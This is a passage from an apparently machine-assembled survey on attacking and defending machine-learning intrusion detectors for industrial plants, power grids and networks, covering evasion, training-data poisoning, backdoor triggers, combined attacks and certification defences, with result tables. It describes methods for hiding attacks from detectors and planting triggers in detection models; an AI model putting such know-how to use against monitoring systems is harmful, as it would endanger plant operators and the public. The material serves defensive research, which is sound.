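| Detector | Data | Clean precision | Clean recall | Accuracy under attack | Precision under attack | Recall under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | SWaT | 0.904 | 0.978 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Support vector machine (SVM) | SWaT | 0.822 | 0.851 | 0.121 | 0.121 | 1 |
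| Naive Bayes | SWaT | 0.428 | 0.850 | 0.502 | 0 | 0 |
| One-class SVM | SWaT | 0.970 | 0.689 | 0.124 | 0 | 0 |
| Decision tree | SWaT | 0.439 | 0.934 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feedforward network with smoothing filter | SWaT | 0.957 | 0.854 | 0.674 | 0.269 | 0.985 |
| LSTM autoencoder | SWaT | 0.578 | 0.801 | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Deep neural network | SWaT | 0.632 | 0.701 | 0.006 | 0 | 0 |
| Convolutional network | SWaT | 0.986 | 0.991 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
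| Naive Bayes, adversarially trained | SWaT | 0.428 | 0.850 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decision tree | BATADAL | 0.165 | 0.508 | 0.002 | 0 | 0 |
| Nearest neighbours | BATADAL | 0.247 | 0.552 | 0.038 | 0.041 | 0.371 |
| Kernel regression | BATADAL | 0.201 | 0.629 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Decision tree, adversarially trained | BATADAL | 0.118 | 0.592 | 0.263 | 0.054 | 0.371 |

The SVM raised an alarm on every reading, since its recall was 1 and its precision was 0.121, the share of attack readings in the data. Ghosh and colleagues misread this result when they count the SVM, along with the feedforward network, as one of the two detectors that kept some robustness. The feedforward network did better, but its scores imply that false alarms rose from about 0.5% of normal readings to about 37%. At one reading a second, that is a false alarm roughly every three seconds.

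The substitute strategy did less damage, leaving the random forest's recall at about 0.71, while CorrShift reduced it to zero. Data altered to fool one detector often fooled another. The random forest misclassified 90% of readings in CorrShift data made for the deep neural network. The convolutional network misclassified only 12.14% of readings in data made for the SWaT decision tree, but this is again the share of readings that are attacks. The network would produce exactly that figure if it classified every reading as normal and missed every attack. The result therefore may not support the researchers' conclusion that attacks transfer poorly between detectors that handle time differently.

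CorrShift's main weakness is that it needs feedback from the detector. It queries the detector once per alterable sensor for every batch, and Erba and colleagues ruled out such queries because the queries could raise the alarm. An attacker with a private copy of the detector could query it safely. CorrShift also shifts all the sensors at once, so its results do not apply to an intruder who controls only a few. The attacker in this model alters readings before they reach the controller, but the tests use stored data, so the controller never reacts to the altered readings.

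### How far physics restricts the attacker

Requiring altered readings to be physically possible does not make a detector safe. Power grids show why. A control centre estimates the state of the grid, v, from measurements z that depend on it approximately as z = Hv, where H is a matrix describing the network. It then checks the mismatch z − Hv. If an attacker adds Hc to the measurements, for any vector c, the estimated state moves by c, and the mismatch is

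(z + Hc) − H(v + c) = z − Hv

The check gives the same result as before because the false measurements describe a different but possible state. In *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026), a search among such alterations on the IEEE 14-bus model reduced a learned detector's macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, from 0.97 to 0.33.

Water plants have their own rules, such as the balance between a tank's inflow and its rising level. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) cites an audit by Cho and colleagues in which rules mined from data flagged only 13 to 16 of 36 undisguised SWaT attacks. How much such rules limit an attacker seems to depend on the plant. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) describes an attack that learns linear relations between sensors and makes only changes that preserve them. Its efficacy score was 91.2 on SWaT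 but 25.6 on WADI.

When a detector classifies network flows, arithmetic and protocols restrict what an attacker can change. In *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation*, Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues (2026) let the attacker change a flow's duration and the number of packets and bytes sent. Totals and rates must then change to match, while the replies, ports and protocol stay unchanged. Their attack moves a malicious flow towards the average harmless one in growing steps, correcting impossible values along the way, until a substitute model classifies it as harmless.

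Erba and colleagues point out that authenticating every sensor signal would stop an intruder from rewriting readings in transit, but would somewhat disrupt normal operations. Authentication might not stop the attack presented in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), which delays readings without changing their values.

### Defences that look for the alteration

Adversarial training, a common defence, adds altered attacks to the training data. In the 14-bus study, an attacker exploiting unmetered parts of the grid had cut recall to 0.26. Adversarial training with physically possible alterations raised it to 0.53, but macro-F1 on clean data fell from 0.89 to 0.84. In the benchmark of Ghosh and colleagues, the adversarially trained naive Bayes detector had the same clean scores as the ordinary one and still caught nothing under attack. Erba and colleagues argue that the method does not apply to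 detectors trained only on normal data, because their training data contains no attacks to alter.

Another approach adds a second detector to look for signs of tampering. Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, built two such detectors for an attack called PANDA. PANDA represents 235 packets as an image, with one 235-bit row per packet, and alters only the 32 bits in each row that record the time since the previous packet. One detector measures the share of the autoencoder's reconstruction error that falls in those 32 columns. The other is a small autoencoder trained only on the timing bits of unaltered traffic.

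The two new detectors caught 99.7% and 98.6% of altered windows in traffic from household devices such as cameras and smart speakers, with two false alarms in 39,058 unaltered windows and one in 1,342. These rates assume that the attacker does not know about the detectors. Bunzel and Siwakoti acknowledge that an attacker who did could change something other than timing. On one smart bulb, the first detector caught only 28% of altered port scans and 24% of altered service scans.

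More basically, the test does not show how well the defence would catch a disguise that survives transmission. When the researchers saved the altered traffic as ordinary packets and read it back, rounding the times removed most of the disguise, and the original autoencoder's scores returned almost to those of the undisguised attack. The 99.7% was measured on altered data that existed only in memory, and the 98.6% on saved traffic that had lost most of its disguise.

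### Two meanings of evasion

All the attackers described so far fit their inputs to the detector, or to a model of what it accepts. Some researchers use "evasion" more loosely, for any malicious input after deployment. Ul Abdeen and colleagues, for example, create their test attacks by changing the correct command by a fixed 40%, 70% or 100% and adding a little noise, regardless of the threshold.

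In the small example, where the correct command is 1.0, those changes give 1.4, 1.7 and 2.0, which all exceed the limit of 1.3. An attacker who knows the limit can send 1.3 and pass every time. Recall on fixed-size commands therefore measures how well a detector detects forgeries of a given size, and a high score is no evidence that it can resist an attacker who chooses the size.

A detector that checks commands, however, limits the damage a well-chosen forgery can do. If the load readings used to compute the expected command are genuine, an accepted command can differ from the expected one by at most τ, and an engineer can calculate what a deviation of that size would do to the feeder. The calculation holds only while the expected command and τ are correct, and an attacker who has already poisoned the detector can make either one wrong.

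## How the two attacks are combined against one detector

The false record of 5.0 has raised the small detector's mean from 1.0 to 2.0, and the operator has raised τ from 0.3 to 1.15 to stop the false alarms. An attacker then sends a forged command of 3.0. The clean detector would have computed a residual of 2.0 and raised an alarm, but the poisoned detector computes a residual of 1.0 and accepts the command. A command of 4.0 would still raise an alarm because its residual is 2.0. The attacker therefore needs both the false record and a command within the new limit of 3.15.

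The right poison also depends on the command the attacker wants to send. An attacker who wanted to send 4.0 from the start would add a record of 7.0 instead of 5.0. The mean would then rise to 2.5 and the largest normal residual to 1.6. If the operator again set τ just above that, at 1.65, the detector would accept commands up to 4.15. A joint attack is coordinated when the attacker chooses the poison and the later input to suit each other, but many joint attacks are not coordinated.

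### Attacks that happen to coincide

Two intruders may attack the same detector without knowing about each other, or mislabelled records may weaken a detector that someone later tries to evade. Ul Abdeen and colleagues test this kind of uncoordinated combination by falsifying 10% or 30% of the training commands and choosing the size of those changes independently of the size of the test attacks.

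Poisoning can even hinder the later evasion attack if the two are not coordinated. Before poisoning, the small detector accepts anything from 0.7 to 1.3, so a forged command of 0.75 passes. After poisoning, it accepts 0.85 to 3.15, so the same command raises an alarm.

Poison made for one attack can also hide another. Walita, Erba and colleagues (2023), in *Blind Concealment from Reconstruction-based Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, tested this with the models and data from the 2021 SWaT poisoning study by Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai. They paired each of the study's seven attacks with the poison made for each of the other six. The poison hid the attack completely in 26 of the 42 pairings and not at all in the other 16. Poison made for any of the three attacks that push a tank's level reading high hid all the others. Poison made for attack 3 hid only attack 16, and vice versa.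 Walita and colleagues present this as a failure to generalise, which seems harsh when 26 of 42 pairings worked, but an attacker could not rely on poison made for one attack to hide another.

### Poisoning that prepares a later attack

The SWaT poisoning studies went further by having the simulated attacker tailor the poison to one planned attack. In 2020, Kravchik and Shabtai also adjusted the size of the attack to suit the poison.

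Poisoning the training data at one plant can help an attack on another plant evade detection. In federated learning, several plants train a shared detector by exchanging model updates instead of data. The simulated attacker in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* controls three of ten plants and trains their copies of the detector on recorded attack readings marked as normal. The shared autoencoder learns to reconstruct those readings, so the same attack can later go undetected. The proposed defence requires each plant to prove that its training data obey the plant's physical rules. It restored 78% of the recall lost to the poisoning, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 97%.

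An attacker need not have chosen the later attack yet. He, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Deferred Poisoning*, make tiny changes to training images so that the resulting classifier works normally but is unusually easy to evade. If the loss at an input x curves upwards, a small change h raises it by at most

slope × h + ½ × σ × |h|²

where σ is the largest curvature of the loss around x. The poison keeps the loss at x about the same and makes σ large. Validation accuracy looks normal because the validation images are unaltered, so h is zero. When the researchers added random noise to one image, the loss of a clean model mostly changed by less than 2, while that of a poisoned model changed by up to 8. The attacker needs access to the whole training set but no knowledge of the model. If the method works on intrusion detectors, an operator who checks a refitted detector only on held-out normal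 data will not notice the poison.

### Backdoors

In a backdoor attack, the attacker poisons the training data so that the model learns to accept any input carrying a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The attacker can then add the trigger to any later attack. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025) classifies backdoors as a combination of poisoning and evasion. Its example of a trigger in network traffic is a particular combination of protocol fields and packet sizes.

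The small detector cannot contain a backdoor because its only input is one number. But suppose that a nearest-neighbour detector takes as input both the command and the state of a switch that is always 0 in normal operation. An attacker adds many training records with the switch at 1 and commands spread from 0 to 5. A command of 3.0 still raises an alarm if the switch is at 0, but passes if the attacker reports the switch as 1. Tests on ordinary data do not reveal the backdoor, because the switch is always 0 in that data.

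Tabular foundation models, a newer type of general-purpose model for data in tables, receive labelled examples together with each query, so false examples take effect immediately, without retraining. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that backdoors planted in those examples gave attackers strong control over the verdicts and barely changed accuracy on clean data. It tests evasion as a separate attack.

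### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors as one problem

Pang, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, write the attacker's whole task as one optimisation problem. In slightly simplified notation:

minimise over θ the average, over all x₀ in T, of [ the minimum over x of ℓ(x, t; θ) ],

subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ ε and s(θ, θ₀) ≤ δ

- T is the set of inputs that the attacker wants misclassified, and x₀ is one of them before any change.
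- x is the altered input. The bound ε limits its distance d from x₀.
- θ₀ is the clean model and θ the poisoned one. The bound δ limits the side effects s, meaning how much the model's verdicts change on inputs outside T.
- t is the verdict the attacker wants, which for an intrusion detector would be "normal". The loss ℓ is small when the model gives that verdict.

If δ = 0, the attacker cannot change the model, and with one target the problem reduces to evasion. If ε = 0, the attacker cannot change the input, and the problem reduces to poisoning. In a backdoor attack, the attacker applies the same change, x − x₀, to every target and wants the same verdict for each.

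Pang and colleagues solve the problem by alternating between the input and the model:

1. Keep the model fixed and alter the input in small gradient steps that reduce ℓ, staying within ε.
2. Keep the altered input fixed and retrain the model on its original data mixed with copies of that input, with a penalty for side effects.
3. Repeat until neither changes much, which typically takes fewer than 20 rounds.

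The combined attack is a nested minimisation, but it is easier to solve than the poisoner's bilevel problem on SWaT data, where the inner level is the defender's training and the attacker can influence it only through the data. In the combined attack, the attacker chooses both the model and the input to reduce the same loss, so alternating between the two works and no implicit gradient is needed.

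### How much the two attacks help each other

Pang and colleagues tested the method on four image collections: everyday objects (CIFAR10 and a 20-class subset of ImageNet), skin lesions (ISIC) and traffic signs (GTSRB). From each collection they took 1,000 test images and gave every image a random wrong class as its target. They measured input change and side effects on scales from 0 to 1, where 1 is the input change evasion alone would need for the same result, or the side effects poisoning alone would cause.

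On the skin lesions, evasion with an input change of 0.2 gave the wrong class a confidence of about 0.25, and poisoning with side effects of 0.2 gave it about 0.4. Combining the attacks at the same settings raised the confidence above 0.8, which is more than the sum of the separate figures. Some gain is expected, because the joint attacker can use both the input change and the poisoning. On the traffic signs, an input change of only 0.05 reduced the side effects by more than 0.48.

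The joint attack still outperformed ordinary evasion after adversarial training. On the skin lesion data, ordinary evasion succeeded less than 40% of the time, while the joint attack succeeded almost 80% of the time with a much smaller input change. The paper describes this change as two orders of magnitude smaller, but the limits it reports, 0.03 and 0.001, differ by a factor of 30.

An attacker can also balance the two attacks to avoid separate checks on inputs and models. On the ImageNet subset, raising the input change from 0 to 0.35 increased one input check's detection rate from 0.17 to 0.53 but lowered a model check's from 0.63 to 0.44. On CIFAR10, an intermediate setting kept the detection rates at 0.29 and 0.43 for two input checks and 0.29 for the model check.

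Pang and colleagues explain the effect with geometry. A classifier separates classes with a boundary, and poisoning makes that boundary bulge until it reaches the target input. Every other input inside the bulge changes class too, so the bulge's volume measures the side effects. If the attacker also moves the target input part of the way towards the boundary, the bulge can be shorter, and its volume shrinks faster than its height. Halving the height of a shallow bulge leaves about a quarter of its volume in three dimensions, and almost none in dozens of dimensions.

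This argument applies only to models flexible enough for poisoning to change their output near one input without changing it much elsewhere. Poisoning the linear formula that ul Abdeen and colleagues use at the inverter tilts or shifts the expected command across a whole range of loads, so the two attacks probably reinforce each other less there.

The experiments also assume an attacker who can alter the model itself, for instance by supplying a ready-made network that the victim reuses. An intruder who can only add records to a historian has much less control. Walita and colleagues point out that a third party may train the detector and would then control the finished model, so some plants may face the stronger attacker.

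### A backdoor in one flow out of 100,000

An attacker may need very little poisoned data to plant a backdoor. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in a neural network that classifies network flows. They used the public CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset, which has more than 80 features per flow. The attacker sets a feature, such as the total time between packets, to a chosen value. The next table gives the success rate for brute-force attacks before and after the researchers' repair.

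| Share of training data poisoned | Success rate | Success rate after repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 28% | 3% |
| 0.002% | 79% | 1% |
| 0.005% | 100% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 100% | 1% |
| 0.05% | 100% | 1% |

In this table, the backdoor worked only 28% of the time for brute-force attacks at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, although the study's main claim is that this rate is enough for an effective backdoor. Other triggers did better. Timing features were generally more effective than packet rates, but poisoning two packet-rate features together brought average success close to 1.0 even at the lowest rates tested. When the researchers poisoned both flow duration and a timing feature, accuracy on clean data stayed at about 0.97, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the backdoor.

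To begin the repair, the defender searches for the trigger by looking for the smallest change to each feature that makes most attack flows pass as harmless. This search can miss the trigger because clean models are also very sensitive to some features. When the trigger was the rate of returning packets, that feature ranked only 21st. The defender therefore trains a second model on a small dataset assumed to be clean, repeats the search on it and ranks features by how much the two models differ. The packet rate ranked first by this measure.

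Next, the defender can either remove training records that contain the suspected trigger and retrain, or disable the neurons that respond most strongly to the trigger and fine-tune the network on clean data. The table reports the second repair. At 0.005% poison, the attack still succeeded 26% of the time after this repair, which is hard to explain because the repair worked well with both less and more poison. Both the comparison and the fine-tuning depend on data that no attacker has touched. The triggers are also simpler than real traffic allows, since a flow cannot, for example, change its duration without changing its packets per second.

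### When more poison helps less

Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, studied a harder target, in which an attack has to get past two models. A classifier decides whether a file is malware, and a drift detector ranks files by how different they look from the training data. A human analyst inspects the top 500. The attacker knows 10% of the training data and uses it to build substitute models.

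The researchers ran evasion and backdoor poisoning as separate scenarios but used the same alteration in both, so success can be compared with and without poison. In the evasion scenario, the alteration disguises malware sent to a clean model. In the poisoning scenario, the attacker first adds it to harmless, correctly labelled files in the training data, so that it also acts as the trigger. The table covers the classifier alone, at the smallest alteration tested.

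| Files | Substitute model used to design the alteration | Without poison | With poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows (Bodmas) | Classifier | 77.7% | 85.5% |
| Windows (Bodmas) | Small autoencoder | 78.5% | 73.7% |
| Android (Androzoo) | Classifier | 72.1% | 87.8% |
| Android (Androzoo) | Small autoencoder | 72.2% | 87.3% |

On the Android files, poison raised the attack's success rate by about 15 percentage points. On the Windows files, it helped in one case and hurt in the other. Larger alterations often succeeded more than 95% of the time without any poison, so it could add little.

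When a drift detector was included, larger alterations or more poison could reduce overall success. Large alterations gave the files values unlike any in the training data, so one of the two drift detectors flagged them. More poison caused trouble when the drift detector used an autoencoder, which must keep the poisoned files distinct in order to rebuild them. There was not enough space for them near the centre of the harmless class, so the autoencoder placed files with the trigger further away. In one set-up with Windows files, raising the number of poisoned files from 100 to 1,000 increased their average distance from that centre from 1.15 to 2.33. The two attacks therefore do not always reinforce each other, and an attacker who adds as much poison as possible may end up worse off.

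### Backdoors in plant data

The main experiment of Walita and colleagues comes closest to a coordinated attack on a water-plant detector. It targets an autoencoder trained on BATADAL, the simulated water network. The trigger is a combination of pump and valve states that never occurs in normal operation. The 12 pumps and valves have 4,096 possible combinations of states, 4,008 of which never appear in the training data. The attacker writes one of these into 2% to 20% of the training records without changing the sensor readings. During a later attack, the attacker reports the same combination to the detector, again leaving the sensor readings unchanged.

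This means the attacker does not have to predict what the sensors will show during the attack, which the SWaT poisoning method requires, or compute false readings while the attack runs. Preparing the strongest version took about 129 seconds.

That version uses the evasion methods of Erba and colleagues to choose its trigger. It reduced average recall over 14 attacks from 0.58 to 0.19, and the detector missed two of them completely. Recall on two others fell only from 0.89 to 0.84 and 0.83. These are the best results the researchers observed. On a separate test set, the best run reduced recall from the clean detector's 0.999 to 0.303, but ten repetitions with different random seeds gave 0.443 to 0.552. An attacker limited to the devices behind one controller reduced average recall over the 14 attacks only to 0.52.

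Walita and colleagues tested the clean detector only on attacks without the trigger, so their experiment does not show how much the poison and the trigger strengthen each other's effect. Some of the drop may come from the false pump and valve states alone. This is especially likely for the strongest version, because its trigger comes from an evasion method. Even without the trigger, poisoning reduced recall on the ordinary test data from 0.597 to 0.465, which an operator with labelled attacks to test on might notice.

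Research on forecasting models shows why the missing comparison matters. A regression detector is a forecaster with a threshold, so backdoors in forecasting models could carry over to it. *The Target Betrays the Trigger* (2026) also tests triggers on models trained on clean data. For the TDBA attack, the trigger's effect on those models was 0.207, compared with an implanted effect of 0.185. For the BackTime attack, the figures were 0.115 and 0.644, so the poison mattered much more there.

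BackTime, introduced in *BACKTIME* (2024), is also hard to find in the training data. It overwrites short stretches of some channels with a trigger, followed by the pattern that the attacker wants the model to predict. In that paper, two anomaly detectors trained on clean data did little better than chance at finding the altered stretches. Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TIMEGUARD*, adapted 13 existing backdoor defences to forecasting and found that most gave little protection. When a filter judges all channels together, most of the data is clean, and the model learns the altered stretches about as easily as the clean ones. Their own defence selects reliable training data channel by channel. *The Target Betrays the Trigger* tested it on one dataset, where it reduced BackTime's success from 0.787 to 0.201. A newer defence, SafeTime, reduced it to 0.162.

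No published study appears to have run a coordinated poisoning and evasion attack on a physical testbed. Erba and colleagues tested only evasion on WADI, and Ozbek and colleagues tested only poisoning on SWaT data. A full trial would have to retrain a detector on poisoned records and then run the matching evasion attack while the plant's controllers respond.

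## Choosing a defence: one stage, two stacked measures, or one method for both

An operator who wants to stop both poisoning and evasion can rely on a defence built for one stage, run a separate defence for each, or use one method designed for both. Most published defences cover a single stage. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) sorted more than 70 poisoning defences, mostly from image recognition, and found only a few studies that looked at poisoning and evasion together.

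### Why most defences cover one stage

One reason is that the two kinds of defence need different access. A defence against poisoning usually needs the training records, the training code or the weights of the finished model, whereas a defence against evasion can work by inspecting the inputs of a running detector. Five of the six families of poisoning defence in the survey act before deployment: they clean the training data, limit the influence of single records during training, look for a backdoor, repair the model, or reconstruct the trigger. The sixth filters live inputs, but it cannot help when poisoning makes a detector miss ordinary attacks, because those inputs carry no trigger. In a plant, the contractor who trains the detector may never see the live channel, and the engineer who installs it may never see the training records.

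Researchers also test the two kinds of defence differently. Poisoning studies vary the share of corrupted records, while evasion studies vary the size of the change to an input. Comparing the SWaT scores of Ozbek and colleagues with those of Ghosh and colleagues does not show how a detector would perform under both attacks. Testing is uneven even among poisoning defences. Cinà and colleagues counted around 50 defences tested against backdoors triggered by a fixed patch, but only about a sixth of all defences had been tested against more than one kind of trigger.

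The mathematics differs too. Let f(x; w) be the verdict of a detector with parameters w on an input x, and let y be the correct verdict. A guarantee against evasion concerns one input and one fixed model:

f(x′; w) = y for every x′ within ε′ of x

A guarantee against poisoning has to hold for every model that the attacker could have caused the defender to train:

f(x; A(D′)) = y for every dataset D′ within ε of D

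D is the clean training data, and A is the whole training procedure, which turns a dataset into parameters. A guarantee for both stages holds when D′ and x′ vary together.

Suppose an attacker of the small detector can change any command, in training or later, by at most 0.04. If the mean is fixed at 1.0, the attacker can lower a forged command of 1.35 only to 1.31. Its residual is then 0.31, still above the threshold of 0.3, so an alarm is guaranteed. If the attacker can also change the training records, the mean can lie anywhere from 0.96 to 1.04. The residual can then fall to 1.31 − 1.04 = 0.27, so an alarm is no longer guaranteed. An alarm is still guaranteed for a forged command of 1.4, because its residual cannot fall below 0.32.

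This takes one line of arithmetic for a mean. It is harder for a neural network, because training involves many updates, each of which depends on many records and on the previous update. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024) point out in *FullCert* that exactly checking even the evasion guarantee for a single input is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is efficient in every case.

The gap that the 2022 survey described has narrowed only a little. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *Amulet*, examined 11 software libraries for testing machine-learning models and found none that could measure how a defence against one threat affects another. Their own library can, and it includes both evasion and backdoors, but its datasets contain images, census records and text, and none of the data comes from an industrial plant. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, complain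 that research still treats threats in isolation, but their unified survey leaves out classical evasion because other surveys already cover it.

### How two sound measures can fail together

A defence that filters the training data and then hardens the model against altered inputs can fail even when each measure passes its own test.

With the small detector, a filter that deletes new records with residuals above 0.3 removes the false 5.0, and the detector fitted without it stops a forged 1.4. But the gradual poisoning described earlier, with 1.3 and then 1.375, gets past the filter, and the detector then accepts 1.4. The filter tests how unusual each record is, before anyone knows which command the attacker will send.

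Filters for larger models have the same weakness. Cinà and colleagues describe an attack by Koh and colleagues that places poisoned records close together so that none of them looks like an outlier. A filter can also delete legitimate records. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) explain in *SoK* that classifiers tend to memorise rare records and need to do so to reach high accuracy. In a plant, rare records include those of start-ups and drained tanks, and removing them will probably cause false alarms the next time the plant starts up.

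Hardening has a different blind spot, because it takes the labels on trust. Adversarial training usually solves this problem:

minimise over w the average, over all records (x, y), of [ the maximum over |δ| ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x + δ; w), y) ]

The inner maximum finds the small change δ that does the most damage to each record, and the outer minimisation trains the model to predict y despite that change. The formula assumes that y is correct. If a poisoner has labelled an attack record as normal, the procedure trains the model to classify that attack and everything within ε of it as normal.

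The survey by Cinà and colleagues includes two measured examples of such interactions. Mehra and colleagues poisoned models that had certified defences against evasion, which reduced both the models' accuracy and the size of the input changes that the certificates covered. Weng and colleagues found that the more effective a model's backdoor was, the harder the model tended to be to evade. A defender who hardens a model against evasion may therefore make a backdoor more effective.

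Duddu and colleagues call such effects unintended interactions and suspect that overfitting and memorisation cause them. In another interaction they mention, adversarial training makes it easier for an outsider to work out whether a given record was in the training data, which matters where plant records are confidential.

*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (2024) presents Def\Con, a quick procedure for checking whether two defences conflict. For three or more defences, it checks every pair. It does not measure how well the combined model performs its ordinary task, so a pair could pass and still produce more false alarms than an operator can handle.

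### When one measure helps the other

Hardening a model against evasion sometimes removes a backdoor as well. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) compares ordinary and adversarial training on data with a planted trigger. The backdoor worked every time at all four levels of poisoning after ordinary training, but at most 5% of the time after adversarial training.

Adversarial training also made the poison easier to notice. With 5% of the data poisoned, ordinary training left a training error of only 1%. Adversarial training left 7%, up from 2% on clean data, and 33% at the heaviest poisoning. A rise like this gives a defender good reason to inspect the records. The heaviest poisoning did weaken the protection against evasion, raising the error rate on altered test inputs from 9% to 19%.

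*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) proves that, for kernel regression models, which predict from similarity to the training records, adversarial training weakens poison made of repeated, mislabelled records. The training makes the model's output less sensitive to input changes in the directions that the poison exploits, but it also makes the model somewhat less effective.

However, *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Niu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) cites work in which adversarial training on poisoned data failed to stop backdoors. The findings need not conflict. Adversarial training teaches a model to ignore changes up to size ε, so it should stop a trigger smaller than ε from working but may not stop a larger one. The trigger that Walita and colleagues planted in simulated water data switches pumps and valves between on and off. This is the largest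 possible change to their states, so the trigger would probably still work after adversarial training.

Filtering and later repair can also complement each other. According to *Pick your Poison* (2023), heavier poisoning is harder to repair but easier to detect. An attacker who faces both measures therefore has to compromise. The defences in that study needed clean data amounting to 1% of one image collection and 2.5% of another, and reduced accuracy by at most 2%. They were less effective against an attacker who could change the model's weights directly.

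Because the results conflict, a defender cannot infer from separate tests whether two measures will work well together. The defender needs to test them together, with both attacks running.

### Removing backdoors and resisting evasion in one procedure

Niu and colleagues based Progressive Unified Defense (PUD), a single procedure for both threats, on an observation about image classifiers. They took 10,000 images from CIFAR-10 and altered each one slightly so that a model would misclassify it, without targeting a particular wrong class. A clean model spread the altered images about evenly over the ten classes, while a model with a backdoor put most of them in the class that the backdoor was designed to produce. In the backdoored model, the altered images also activated much the same neurons as images carrying the trigger.

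PUD uses that resemblance to remove a backdoor without knowing the trigger:

1. Make altered images that fool the suspect model, and train it further on them with their correct labels. Because these images resemble triggered ones, the training breaks the link between the trigger and the attacker's class.
2. Use the partly repaired model, together with a separate filter, to find poisoned images in the small dataset used for the repair.
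3. Train the model to unlearn the poisoned images, and repeat.

As the backdoor fades, the first step turns into ordinary adversarial training and starts to protect against evasion.

The defender needs the finished model and a small labelled dataset, which may contain some poison. PUD does not require the original training data, so it would suit a plant that bought its detector from a contractor. It offers no guarantee, however, and the evidence for it comes from tests on images. Niu and colleagues report that in those tests it removed backdoors better than earlier methods and was competitive with the most advanced defences against evasion.

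PUD may not carry over to intrusion detectors. If a detector has only two verdicts, normal and attack, an altered attack that fools it is always classified as normal, with or without a backdoor, so the uneven spread across classes can't reveal the backdoor. The resemblance inside the network might remain, but that would need testing. An autoencoder trained on normal data has no classes. PUD also doesn't address poison that works without a trigger, such as the records that shifted the small detector's mean.

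### Proving a limit for both stages

FullCert, the method of Lorenz and colleagues, uses proof instead of testing. It extends the ±0.04 calculation from a mean to a neural network. Each training value becomes an interval from ε below the recorded value to ε above it. Training then runs on these intervals, so each weight ends up as a range that includes every value the attacker could have produced. At deployment, the input also becomes an interval, and FullCert certifies the verdict if every output in the resulting range gives the correct class.

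The ranges also include values that no attacker could produce, and they widen with every training step. Each update subtracts an interval of gradients from an interval of weights, and subtracting intervals adds their widths. For example, [5, 6] minus [1, 2] is [3, 5]. After enough updates, the ranges are too wide to prove anything.

This limits the method to small changes and small problems. On Two-Moons, an artificial dataset with two numbers per record, FullCert certified 75% of test verdicts as correct when each value could change by up to 0.001. On images of handwritten 1s and 7s, it certified 60% for changes of up to 0.0001. Both tasks have two classes, so guessing would be right about half the time. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, 0.0001 is about a fortieth of the smallest brightness step in an 8-bit image. Pretraining the model on 100 clean records raised the certified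 share.

The guarantee also assumes that the attacker changes every value slightly. That might describe a sensor that always reads slightly high, but the guarantee does not cover an added record of 5.0 or a reversed label. BagFlip, an earlier method, covers changes to a small share of the labels or features in the training and test data, but it has to train 1,000 models and its guarantees hold only with high probability. When Lorenz and colleagues compared the two methods, neither protected against the kind of attack the other covers.

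For very small models, the worst damage that poisoning can do can be calculated exactly. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) expresses the attacker's changes, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver then searches for the most harmful poisoning that the rules allow. If it finishes, no worse attack exists under those rules. If it runs out of time, it still returns a valid limit on the damage, though that limit may be pessimistic. Interval methods could not guarantee anything on the same problems.

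All the models in these tests were linear, with at most ten inputs, and the largest training set had 320 records. On a set of 100 points, the solver could prove the worst case within an hour for up to five reversed labels but not for six. The result holds for one random starting point and one order of the records. It covers records the attacker alters or replaces, but not records the attacker adds, and it does not cover evasion. Sosnin and colleagues describe how to let the attacker also alter test inputs, as a backdoor requires, but did not test this.

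For a detector that checks commands, a limit on poisoning might be enough. If poisoning can move the expected command by at most d, no accepted command can differ from the clean detector's expectation by more than τ + d, assuming that τ and the load readings are genuine. In the ±0.04 example, the maximum difference is 0.34. The formula that ul Abdeen and colleagues use at the inverter has only four coefficients, about the size of the models in these tests, but its training set may be too large for the solver. Sosnin and colleagues did not try an intrusion detector.

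### Checking training data against physics

A filter can also judge records by whether the plant could have produced them. In the shared water-plant detector of *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, published in September 2026, each plant has to show that its training data obey two kinds of physical relation:

- A running pump or open valve passes roughly its usual flow, and a stopped pump passes none.
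- A tank's level changes in line with the difference between inflow and outflow.

Software finds these relations in a clean recording and gives each one a tolerance of 1.5 times the deviation that only 0.1% of normal readings exceed. The check rejects a batch of training data if more than 1% of its readings break a relation. A recorded attack counts as visible to the check if it exceeds the same 1% limit.

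| Testbed | Relations found | Attacks visible | Share of attack readings in those attacks | Normal readings that break a relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT, strict criteria | 5 | 12 of 35 | 10% | 0.21% |
| SWaT, looser criteria | 9 | 20 of 35 | 82% | 0.36% |
| WADI | 7 | 3 of 14 | 20% | 0.14% |

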